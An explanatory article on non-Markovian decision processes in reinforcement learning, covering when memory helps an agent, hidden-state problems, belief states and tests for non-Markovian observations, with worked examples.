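# Non-Markovian decision processes: when an agent's behaviour depends on its history

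## What the Markov assumption says and when it makes history irrelevant

A decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment that responds partly by chance. At each step, the agent receives some information, acts, and collects a numerical reward, and its action helps determine the environment's next state. The most widely used model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s and which is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. It assumes that the environment's present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. A non-Markovian decision process (NMDP) drops that assumption, so what happens next, or what earns a reward, may depend on the whole sequence of earlier events. Most theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from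 rewards by trial and error, starts from the MDP.

The assumption is easy to break. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues, 2025) uses the follow-up of cancer patients as a running example. A doctor tracks one biomarker, which stays at a normal level during remission and climbs during relapse. Surgery lowers it at once, and chemotherapy lowers it gradually. If the risk of relapse is the same every month, however long the remission has lasted, today's level is all the doctor needs. But if the risk grows with time in remission, or repeated chemotherapy makes a resistant relapse more likely, two patients with the same level today can have different prospects, and the doctor also needs to know their histories. In practice, the doctor measures the marker only occasionally and with error, so even today's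 level is uncertain.

### The pieces of the model

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and collects a reward $r_t$. The history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to the present step:

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The state $s_t$ is the condition of the environment that, together with the next action, determines the probabilities of what follows. An observation may reveal the state fully, partly or not at all.

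A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the choice may be random. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation. A history-dependent policy may choose differently after different histories even when the current observation is the same. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode or, for an unending run, the discounted sum $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually aims to maximize the expected return.

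In an MDP the agent sees the state, so $o_t = s_t$. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and a reward function $r(s, a)$, and it satisfies the Markov property:

$$P(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t = s, a_t = a) = p(s' \mid s, a).$$

Everything before $s_t$ drops out of the right-hand side. The same holds for the reward. This is what makes the Bellman equation possible, the central equation of the subject. Write $V^*(s)$ for the best expected return from state $s$. Then

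$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The equation assigns one number to each next state $s'$. This is enough only because, under the Markov property, the prospects from $s'$ don't depend on how the agent got there. An infinite-horizon discounted problem with a thousand states therefore has a thousand unknowns, however long the agent runs.

Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, give a clean version of the general case. Their episodic NMDP has a set of observations, a set of actions, an episode length $H$, and at each step a transition rule and a reward function that both take the entire past as input:

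$$o_{t+1} \sim p_t(\cdot \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, a_1, \dots, a_t), \qquad r_t = r_t(o_1, \dots, o_t, a_1, \dots, a_t).$$

An MDP is the special case in which only the last observation and action matter. A chatbot is an example of the general case, with the user as its environment. A user's "yes" can't be understood without knowing the question, and the user's satisfaction depends on the whole conversation.

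No practical agent can condition on an ever-growing record, so Kar and colleagues equip theirs with an agent state, an idea they take from earlier work by Dong and colleagues. The agent state $z_t$ is the agent's own summary of its history. At each step the agent computes a new summary from the previous one, its last action and the new observation, and then acts on the summary alone:

$$z_t \sim \nu_t(\cdot \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \phi_t(\cdot \mid z_t).$$

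For the chatbot, $z_t$ might hold the user's intent and the names mentioned so far. This agent state is often confused with the environment's state, which is a fact about the world, but it is only the agent's own record and may be a poor one. If the record has room to store any possible history, an agent of this form can imitate any history-dependent policy.

### Why memory gains nothing in an MDP

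In an MDP, history-dependent policies offer no advantage for the usual aim of maximizing expected reward. This follows from a theorem that Derman and Strauch proved in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (1966). A policy is Markov if it depends only on the current state and the step number. For any history-dependent policy $\pi$ in an MDP with a fixed starting state, there is a Markov policy $\pi'$, in general a randomized one, with exactly the same probability of each state-action pair at each step. Puterman's standard textbook on MDPs includes the result as Theorem 5.5.1, and *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) calls it the Derman-Strauch Lemma.

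The construction is simple. Consider all the runs of $\pi$ that stand in state $s$ at step $t$. They arrived by different routes, and $\pi$ may treat them differently. Let $\pi'$ take each action with its average frequency across those runs:

$$\pi'_t(a \mid s) = P_\pi(a_t = a \mid s_t = s).$$

The proof that the two policies match goes step by step. At the start both are in the same state, and by construction they take each action there with the same probability. Now suppose they match at step $t$. The probability of finding the environment in $s'$ one step later is

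$$P(s_{t+1} = s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

The first factor is the same for both policies by supposition. The second is the same by the Markov property, because $p$ does not depend on how the run reached $s$. So the state probabilities match at step $t+1$, and by construction the action probabilities match there too. The same argument then applies to each later step.

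What follows for rewards takes one more line. The expected return is

$$\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} \sum_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, r(s,a),$$

and the only thing in it that depends on the policy is the set of probabilities that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ share. They therefore earn the same, and no use of memory can beat the best Markov policy. The dice in $\pi'$ stand in for distinctions between histories that it no longer draws. An optimal policy can do without them: *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) restates the standard result that an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return has an optimal policy that uses neither dice nor a clock.

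Usage varies on whether a rule that depends on the time step counts as memoryless. Derman and Strauch call their replacement rules memoryless even though the rules may change from one step to the next. They allowed this because, when the goal concerns long-run averages and must satisfy side constraints, the best rule can be one that doesn't treat every step alike.

For discounted problems, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) show in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that every history-dependent policy has the same occupancies as some policy that depends only on the current state and not on the time step. The occupancy of a state-action pair is the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. They knew of no earlier formal proof, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces the result to work by Borkar from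 1988.

Their example has a single state and two actions, one that loops back to the state and one that ends the episode. The original policy loops exactly $n$ times and then stops. For $n = 2$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, the discounted visits are $1 + 1/2 = 1.5$ for looping and $1/4$ for stopping. The replacement policy therefore loops with probability $1.5/1.75 = 6/7$ and stops with probability $1/7$ at every step, regardless of how many times it has looped. It has the same discounted visits as the original, but its runs vary in length. The original always takes three actions, while the replacement stops on its first action in one run out of seven and takes exactly three actions in only about one run out of ten.

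### Where the theorem stops

That difference matters when the objective depends on how the steps of a single run relate to one another. It doesn't affect an objective that is a sum of rewards, because each reward can be averaged separately and the averages added.

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, study an agent with no reward whose task is to visit all states as evenly as possible. In their example, the agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to tour both. A person would tour one room and then the other. An agent whose policy depends only on its current position can't take into account which room it has already toured when it returns to the middle, so the best it can do is choose a room at random each time, with equal probability. It then tours the left room twice with probability 1/4, the right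 room twice with probability 1/4, and each room once with probability 1/2 (the paper mistakenly gives the three outcomes equal probability).

The usual measure of evenness is entropy, which is zero when all visits fall in one place and largest when they spread equally. Counting only rooms, a run that visits each room once has an entropy of 1 bit, and a run that repeats a room has 0. Over many runs, the coin-flipper spends half its time in each room, so the entropy of its average behaviour is 1 bit, but the average entropy of its individual runs is only half a bit. The policy with memory scores 1 bit on both. Earlier work optimized the entropy of average behaviour, for which the theorem applies and memory is useless. Mutti and colleagues argue that someone who gets a single run should care about the average entropy of individual runs.

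The two-rooms example slightly overstates the need for memory, because a policy that knows only its current state and the step number could go left at the start and right at half-time. Nothing in that world is random, so the step number already reveals what the agent has done. In their small experiments, Mutti and colleagues compare against policies that don't know the step number, and they claim similar results against policies that do only in stochastic environments. The case for memory is solid there. In *River Swim*, a three-state chain whose far end is hard to reach, the best policies with and without memory reached the far end equally well in ten steps, but only the one with memory then evened out its visits to the other states. However, finding the best history-dependent policy for this aim is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless a central conjecture of computer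 science is false.

*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) gives an example with rewards. Developers often let a language model attempt a programming task or a proof several times and score it on its best attempt. With $K$ attempts, the objective is the expected maximum of $K$ returns, which is not a sum.

Consider two attempts at a task with two actions. The safe action pays 1/2 but fails, paying 0, with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The risky action pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. A Markov policy here may know which attempt it is on, but not how the first one went. Its best plan for small $\varepsilon$ is to play safe once and risky once. The risky attempt succeeds a quarter of the time; when it does not, the safe attempt still yields 1/2 with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

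$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12 (1-\varepsilon) = \tfrac58 - \tfrac38\varepsilon.$$

An agent that remembers the first attempt can do better. It plays safe first. If that pays, 1/2 is in the bank and a gamble costs nothing, so it plays risky, for an expected best of 5/8. If the safe action fails, it plays safe again, for $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. Altogether:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\tfrac58 + \varepsilon\,\tfrac{1-\varepsilon}{2} = \tfrac58 - \tfrac18\varepsilon - \tfrac12\varepsilon^2.$$

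With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent with memory has an expected return of 0.6075, about 3 percent more than the best Markov policy's 0.5875. Poiani and colleagues construct other problems in which the ratio of the two returns approaches at least 1.24 as the number of attempts grows.

Poiani and colleagues prove that the agent needs to remember only the current state, the best return from earlier attempts, and the reward collected so far in the present one. If it ignores either of the last two, it does worse in some problems. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) takes the same approach to aims that concern the spread of the return as well as its average, and the policies it studies can depend on a second variable alongside the original state. So although the theorem fails for these aims, a little extra memory is often enough to repair it, provided someone works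 out which part of the history the aim depends on.

The theorem can also fail to apply for a reason unrelated to the shape of the aim. Its proof assumes that $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the same whatever policy is in use. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) considers an employer who pays a worker at each step, sees the outcomes but not the worker's actions, and announces the payment policy in advance. Several routes may lead to the same state, some of them better for the employer. An employer who remembers the history can threaten to cut future pay if the worker arrives by the wrong route. A Markov employer, who pays by the current state alone, cannot make that threat and in some cases earns strictly less. Because the worker responds to the announced policy, replacing it with a Markov policy changes the worker's behaviour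 and so can change $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which the proof does not allow. Here too, a compact summary can replace the full history, because the employer needs to track only how much the worker can still expect to earn.

### Calling the history the state

Any NMDP can be turned into an MDP by taking the whole history as the state. The next history is the present one with an action and an observation added, and by definition its probability depends only on the present history and the action. The Markov property therefore holds, and so do the Bellman equation and every theorem about MDPs. Wang and Li (2025), in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, formalise this in category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, and prove that MDPs and NMDPs are in that sense equivalent.

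When the agent's full history is treated as its state, no state recurs within a run, because the history grows longer at every step. Another episode could reproduce the same history, but this is unlikely. With 2 actions and 2 observations, each step adds one of 4 combinations, so after 20 steps there are $4^{20}$ possible histories, about 1.1 trillion. The Bellman equation has a separate unknown for each. An agent that learns by trying an action in a state many times and averaging the results will therefore rarely see the same state twice.

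Any process is Markovian if the state can be the entire past, so the assumption is informative only when someone names a smaller state and claims that it is enough. The doctor in Cleynen and colleagues' example would be making such a claim by treating every patient in remission alike. Most methods for non-Markovian problems are attempts to find such a state, or an acceptable approximation. Mutti and colleagues mention a window of the last few steps, a running count of visits that gives older ones less weight, and a neural network that updates its own summary of the past. In their simplest test problem, a window of two steps was enough for perfect exploration, but in *River Swim* any window shorter than the whole run reduced performance.

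### Where history enters

Whether an agent's behaviour depends on its history is a separate question from whether its environment is Markovian. Laroche and colleagues' loop-counting policy depends on the past, yet its environment has only one state and is trivially Markovian. Ordinary training methods also produce history-dependent behaviour in Markovian environments, for instance when an agent updates its policy in the middle of an episode. A chatbot that answers each message without reading the previous ones follows a memoryless policy in a non-Markovian environment, though it will probably do badly.

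The theorem also implies that an observer can't detect an agent's memory from a table of how often it took each action in each state at each step, because some Markov policy will always fit that table perfectly. Detecting memory requires looking at how choices within the same run are related.

History can enter at four places, and they call for different remedies.

- **The state may be hidden.** The environment is an MDP underneath, but the agent sees only part of it, as the doctor sees occasional noisy readings. This is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Past observations matter because they are evidence about the present state, and an agent that knows the model can condense them into a belief state, a probability for each thing the state might be.
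- **The reward may look back.** A courier who earns a fee for reaching an address only after picking up the parcel can see exactly where everything is on the map and still needs to know what has already happened. A small automaton that tracks progress, called a reward machine, is one remedy.
- **The agent itself may carry the past,** in notes, in the internal activity of a network, or in a policy that keeps changing as it learns. The environment can be entirely Markovian. The agent may gain no reward from its memory, and yet an observer who wants to predict its next action needs the history. Learning that continues from one episode to the next falls outside Laroche and colleagues' theorem, since such an agent has no fixed pattern of visits to match; they can match only the pooled record of the episodes it has already completed.
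- **The evaluator may judge whole runs.** In the example with two attempts, the transitions are Markovian and so is each reward. Only the scoring rule, which takes the better of two attempts, makes the first attempt relevant to the second. An evaluator may also see just a part of the run, in which case two runs that differ in what the agent did can receive the same score.

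## Two states that look the same: acting without memory

History matters when two different states produce the same observation. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives the smallest example, with two states, two actions and a single observation. The agent sees the same thing at every step, so it cannot tell from its observations which state it is in.

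The two states are called left and right. Action A always puts the agent in the left state, and action B always puts it in the right one. Changing state gives a reward of $R$, and staying in the same state gives $-R$. The agent should therefore play B in the left state and A in the right state.

Take $R = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that can see the state earns 1 at every step, for a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. An agent with neither sight nor memory has only two deterministic policies, always A and always B. If it always plays A and starts in the right state, it earns 1 once, and then it sits in the left state and loses 1 at every step:

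$$1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - \dots = 1 - 9 = -8.$$

If it starts in the left state, it loses at every step and gets −10. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step wins as often as it loses on average, so its expected return is 0. An agent that alternates between A and B makes at worst one wrong move, at the start, and then wins every time, so its return is at worst $-1 + 9 = 8$.

| Policy | Return from its better start | Return from its worse start |
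|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 | 10 |
| Always the same action | −8 | −10 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates A and B | 10 | 8 |

The deterministic agent loses at least 18 by confusing the two states. In general, it loses at least $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $R$ grows. This unlimited growth is slightly weak evidence of the harm, since raising $R$ makes the rewards and penalties larger for every agent. The reward per step is more informative, because after the first move the deterministic agent gets the worst available reward at every step. Singh and colleagues used the example to argue against the hope that algorithms built for MDPs would degrade gracefully when the Markov property fails a little.

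The coin helps because any fixed action drives the agent into the one state where that action is wrong. If the agent plays A with probability $p$, it changes state on a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of its moves in the long run, and its average reward is

$$2p(1-p) - \big[1 - 2p(1-p)\big] = -(2p-1)^2.$$

This is −1 for a fixed action and reaches its maximum, 0, at $p = 1/2$. Randomizing therefore gains one point per step over a fixed action, although an optimal policy in an MDP never needs to randomize.

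An agent that remembers its last action can do better than one that chooses at random. A always leads left and B always leads right, so the agent can work out where it is from its last action. It needs only one bit of memory instead of the whole history, and it has to guess only on the first move. If both starts are equally likely, alternating between A and B earns 9 on average, and no agent that can't see the state can do better.

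Singh and colleagues also found that hidden states make it unclear what counts as the best policy. In an MDP, some policy is best from every state. With hidden states, there may be no policy that is best from every observation, because changing the policy changes both the expected future reward from each hidden state and how likely each hidden state is given an observation. They recommend ranking policies by average reward per step, which gives each policy a single score.

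### What standard algorithms learn from observations

The simplest way to handle a hidden state is to ignore the problem and give the observations to an ordinary learning algorithm as if they were states. One such algorithm is TD(0), the basic form of temporal-difference learning, which estimates the expected return of a fixed policy. After each step it adjusts its estimate for the observation it has just left:

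$$V(o_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(o_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1})\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. The estimate moves toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next observation. Singh and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions on the learning rate and a policy that keeps visiting all the states, TD(0) settles on the solution of

$$V(o) = \sum_s P^\pi(s \mid o)\Big[r^\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P^\pi(o' \mid s)\,V(o')\Big].$$

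Here $P^\pi(s \mid o)$ is the long-run share of visits to observation $o$ in which the hidden state is $s$, and $r^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward in that state under policy $\pi$. The correct value of an observation is $\sum_s P^\pi(s \mid o)V^\pi(s)$, the average of the true values of the states behind it. TD(0)'s error comes from the last term of its equation, which uses the value of the next observation. That observation may blend several states, even when the path the agent took to it would identify the current state.

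Their six-state example shows the error. Two observations, X and Y, both lead without reward to a third, Z. Two hidden states produce Z, and only one of them gives a reward of 2. The agent always reaches that state from X but not from Y, so X is worth more. Even with more data, TD(0) would give X and Y the same value, because it uses only the immediate reward and the next observation, which are zero and Z in both cases.

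Q-learning has the same weakness and another of its own. It estimates $Q(o,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. For an agent that explores with a fixed policy $\pi$ and keeps trying every action, Singh and colleagues showed that the estimates converge to the solution of

$$Q(o,a) = \sum_s P^\pi(s \mid o,a)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(o',a')\Big].$$

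In an MDP the observation identifies the state, so the weights $P^\pi(s \mid o,a)$ disappear and the answer doesn't depend on how the agent explored, which is one of the main attractions of Q-learning. With hidden states, the weights remain and depend on the exploration policy. Kaelbling (1996) similarly notes that transition probabilities change with the policy when the environment isn't Markovian, so a policy that looks better when judged on old data produces different data once the agent adopts it.

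The two-state problem shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose the agent explores by playing A 80 percent of the time. It then spends 80 percent of its time in the left state, where B is correct. The average immediate reward is 0.6 for B and −0.6 for A, and the equation gives

$$Q(B) = 0.6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6, \qquad Q(A) = -0.6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 4.8.$$

Q-learning's estimates therefore favour always playing B, with a predicted return of 6. An agent that follows this policy gets −8 or −10. If it explores again, this time mostly with B, the estimates swap and favour A. Singh and colleagues conjecture that Q-learning won't in general find even the best deterministic memoryless policy.

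The failure isn't universal, though. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, proved that Q-learning still finds the correct optimal values when all histories that the agent treats as one state have the same optimal value for each action:

$$Q^*(h,a) = Q^*(h',a) \quad \text{whenever } h \text{ and } h' \text{ look the same to the agent.}$$

The chances of what happens next may still differ between the histories. The result also assumes bounded rewards and an agent that keeps returning to every state it distinguishes and trying every action there. Under these assumptions, the exploration policy does not affect the answer. Histories that look the same must also have the same optimal action values, because a table with one value per apparent state and action cannot hold two different values for the same entry. The two-state problem violates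 this condition because action A, followed by optimal play, is worth 10 in the right state and 8 in the left.

One example has four hidden states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, of which the agent sees only the last digit. There is only one action, so the agent only has to learn values. State 10 always moves to 01, while state 00 moves to 01 or 10 with equal probability. The observation 0 is therefore not Markovian, because what comes next depends on whether the hidden state is 00 or 10. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards give both states the same value, 4.74. State 10 gives no reward but always moves to a more valuable state, while state 00 gives a reward of about 0.24 but moves to a more valuable state only half the time. In the experiment, Q-learning converged to the correct values.

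In a second example, the environment accepts the agent's inputs with a probability that depends on the share it has accepted so far, so no finite set of hidden states describes it. Q-learning again converged, because Majeed and Hutter chose rewards that exactly cancel the effect of the changing probability. Such exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a real task. They leave open whether nearly equal values would be enough, which would make the result more useful in practice. A designer can also use the condition to choose the states, by merging histories only when their optimal values agree. This can produce fewer states than the Markov property would allow.

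### Finding the best memoryless policy

An engineer may still choose a memoryless policy because it takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect, but finding a good one is hard. Deciding whether any deterministic memoryless policy meets a given target is NP-complete, a result that Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, credit to Michael Littman's 1994 work and an earlier paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. So here too, an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

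Letting the agent randomize its actions doesn't make the search easier. Vlassis and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for an agent that observes nothing and only has to pick one fixed set of action probabilities. The same hardness results apply to agents with a little memory because, as *My Brain is Full* (2013) points out, a policy with $k$ memory states is a memoryless policy on a larger problem, whose states pair each original state with a memory state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) narrows the set of policies to search by proving that every POMDP has an optimal memoryless policy with only limited randomness.

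These are worst-case results, and Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, suspected that ordinary problems might be easier. They used an algorithm called Sarsa(λ), which keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of the agent's recent observations and actions. Each new reward updates all of them in proportion to how fresh their traces are, so an action can get credit for a reward that arrives several steps later, even if the agent passes through a confusing observation in between. In the six-state example, X would get credit for the reward of 2. The parameter λ sets how slowly the traces fade, and values between 0.8 and 0.975 worked best.

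They tested it on four navigation and docking problems that other researchers had published. The last column of the table gives the best result they cite for an agent that sees its position or tracks a belief state.

| Problem and measure | Memoryless | With past observations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with 46 starting squares: total steps to the goal | 416 | not tested | 404, position visible |
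| Office with 89 states: runs that reach the goal within 251 steps | 77% | not tested | 58.6%, beliefs |
| 4-by-3 grid: reward per step | 0.024 | 0.112 (one) | 0.12, beliefs |
| Docking shuttle: reward per step | 1.02 | 1.37 (one), 1.804 (two) | 1.809, beliefs |

The first problem has about $10^{18}$ possible memoryless policies. Sarsa(λ) matched the best of them, which Littman had found with a search that took much more computation. In the two smallest problems, Loch and Singh checked every memoryless policy and confirmed that Sarsa(λ) had found the best one.

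The algorithm did well on all four problems, but memoryless policies did well on only two. In the 4-by-3 grid, the best one earns a fifth of what an agent with beliefs earns, because three squares look alike and one of them lies next to a penalty. The agent has to go north in that square to avoid the penalty, so it also goes north in the other two. In the top-left corner, this means walking into the wall until a random slip carries it east. Remembering one previous observation fixes nearly all of this, and remembering two does the same in the shuttle problem. Four problems are too few to show how common good memoryless policies are, but Loch and Singh conjecture that well-designed engineering problems tend to have them, or at least good policies with a short memory.

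All these policies are deterministic. *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (Williams and Singh, 1998) tested an algorithm that learns action probabilities. On the two-state problem, it started by playing A 10 percent of the time and approached 50 percent. On the 4-by-3 grid, it reached 0.047 per step, about twice the best deterministic result but well below 0.12. The algorithm also learned to assign incoming jobs to three servers, seeing only each job's type and not how busy the servers were. The best deterministic rule sends each job to the server that specialises in it and places 87 percent of jobs. The learned policy sometimes sent a job elsewhere and placed 95 percent. Choosing actions at random can recover part of the performance lost when the state is hidden, and it helps most where a fixed rule would keep overloading the same place.

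### Detecting the problem from data

A designer rarely knows in advance whether the observations are good enough. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, turn the weakness of TD(0) into a test. TD(0) trusts its own estimate after a single step. The Monte Carlo method does the opposite: it waits until the end of the run and averages the returns that actually followed each observation and action. TD(λ) covers the range between them, with TD(0) at λ = 0 and Monte Carlo at λ = 1. In an MDP every λ leads to the same values. If the values disagree, the observations are missing something. The lambda discrepancy is the size of the disagreement,

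$$\Lambda = \big\lVert Q^{\lambda_1} - Q^{\lambda_2} \big\rVert,$$

averaged in some way over observations and actions. An agent can compute it without knowing what the hidden states are, or even how many there are.

Suppose an agent in the two-state problem plays A with probability 0.8 and is equally likely to start in either state. TD(0) estimates the return after playing A at about −3.46, and Monte Carlo estimates it at about −4.00. The Monte Carlo estimate is lower because A leaves the agent in the left state, where its next action is probably wrong. TD(0) doesn't capture this because the next observation is the same after either action. If the agent plays A with probability $p$, the gap is $\gamma\,\lvert 1-2p\rvert$ for each action, so it disappears only when $p = 1/2$.

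Allen and colleagues prove that if any memoryless policy produces a discrepancy in a given problem, almost every policy does, and a small random change to a policy that produces none will nearly always reveal it. But some problems produce no discrepancy under any policy. In their Parity Check example, the agent sees one colour, then a second, and must then go up if the colours belong to the same family and down if they don't. Neither colour alone is enough to tell which way is right, so every observation has an expected return of zero by either method, and the test detects no problem. Allen and colleagues fix this by adding one bit of memory with randomly chosen update rules, which breaks the symmetry and almost always produces a discrepancy.

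The guarantees also apply only to values that have converged, and an agent's values are still changing while it learns. Even so, when Allen and colleagues trained networks with memory to reduce the discrepancy as well as to earn reward, the networks did significantly better on all four large test problems, which included versions of Battleship and Pac-Man with limited sight.

Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, tests the observations directly and doesn't use values at all. The method first trains a random forest, a flexible statistical model, to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. It then takes the errors that remain and fits two simple linear models to them. One uses the current observation and action, and the other also uses the two previous observations and actions.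 The score is the share of the error that the extra history removes:

$$\text{MVS} = \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{current}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{history}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{current}}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on held-out data, and negative results count as zero. If the observations are Markovian, history can't help and the score should be close to zero.

In the most convincing experiment, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. With positions and velocities visible, the score was 0.00. When Mysore hid the velocities, it rose to 0.42, and a memoryless agent's reward fell from the maximum of 500 to 43. An agent that also received the two previous observations, from which it could work out the velocities, achieved a reward of 500. But the 0.42 came from a trained agent's data. On data from an agent acting at random, the score was 0.002, so a designer who ran the test before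 training would have missed the problem.

A larger experiment went less well. Mysore tested 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, adding sensor noise in which part of each error carries over to the next step, at six levels of carry-over. The score should rise with more carry-over, but it rose in only 7 combinations, fell in 8 and showed no clear trend in one. Mysore's explanation is that when observations consist of only a few numbers, the random forest can learn the noise pattern itself, leaving nothing for the second stage to find. This can't fully explain the results, because the score rose in the pole-balancing task, which has four numbers per observation, and fell for two of the three algorithms in a hopping task with eleven. The method also has no known error rates. An earlier test by Shi and colleagues has statistical guarantees, but it only detects whether there is a violation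 and doesn't measure how serious it is.

Even with more reliable statistics, the score would miss some cases where memory matters, because it measures how well history predicts the next observation and leaves out rewards. In the two-state problem, the next observation is always the same, so history can't improve the prediction, even though remembering one action can raise the return by up to 18 points.

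## A robot in a corridor: tracking a hidden position with beliefs

An agent in the two-state problem can work out exactly where it is from its last action. Usually, though, an agent's history only shows that some hidden states are more likely than others, and the agent has to act on those probabilities. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this with a robot in a corridor of four cells.

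The four cells are numbered from west to east, and cell 3 is the goal. The robot recognises the goal when it gets there, but the other three cells look alike. The robot can try to move east or west. The move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot goes the opposite way. If a wall blocks it, it stays where it is. At the start it is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4.

This is a POMDP. It has the states, actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and rewards $r(s,a)$ of an MDP. It also has a set of observations and an observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The observation function can describe states that look alike, as in the corridor, or a sensor that makes mistakes. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a sensor that correctly distinguishes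 between two states 80 percent of the time.

### Updating the belief

The robot keeps a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each cell. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it computes a new belief $b'$ with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = P(s' \mid o, a, b) = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\, P(s' \mid a, b)}{P(o \mid a, b)} = \frac{O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}.$$

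The sum in the numerator is the predicted probability that the move took the robot to $s'$, taking into account every cell it might have started in. Multiplying by $O(o \mid s', a)$ corrects this prediction using what the robot saw, and dividing by the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot moves east twice and doesn't see the goal either time.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
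|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| First move east, prediction | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| No goal in sight | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Second move east, prediction | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| No goal in sight | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

In the first prediction, the robot can arrive in cell 2 only by a successful move from cell 1, which has probability $0.9 \times 1/3 = 0.3$. It ends up in cell 1 if its move fails there, because the wall stops it, or if its move fails in cell 2, with total probability $0.1/3 + 0.1/3 = 0.067$. It stays in cell 4 if it was already there and its move succeeded, because the other wall stops it, also with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.333 is the probability of reaching the goal. The robot doesn't see the goal, so it sets the goal's entry to zero and divides the others by their total, 0.667.

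By the end, the robot has seen only identical cells, but its belief makes cell 4 more than four times as likely as cell 2. If it now moves west, it reaches the goal with probability $0.9 \times 0.736 + 0.1 \times 0.164 = 0.68$. If it moves east again, the probability is only 0.22. A memoryless policy can't use this difference because the current observation is the same as at the start.

The robot needs to remember more than the most likely cell. After the first move, cells 2 and 4 are equally likely, and the goal lies east of one and west of the other. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A Kalman filter, a standard engineering method that tracks one best estimate and a margin of error around it, can't represent this uncertainty, but a belief can because it has a separate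 entry for every state.

### Why the belief can replace the history

The robot could have stored its whole history instead, but it would gain nothing by doing so. Let $b_h$ be the belief after history $h$. The probability that the next state is $s'$ and the next observation is $o$ is

$$P(s', o \mid h, a) = O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a)\, b_h(s).$$

The right-hand side depends on the history only through $b_h$, so two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for the next observation. They also give the same next belief after each observation, so the same holds at every later step. The expected reward, $\sum_s b_h(s)\, r(s,a)$, also depends on the history only through $b_h$. The belief is therefore a sufficient statistic for the history.

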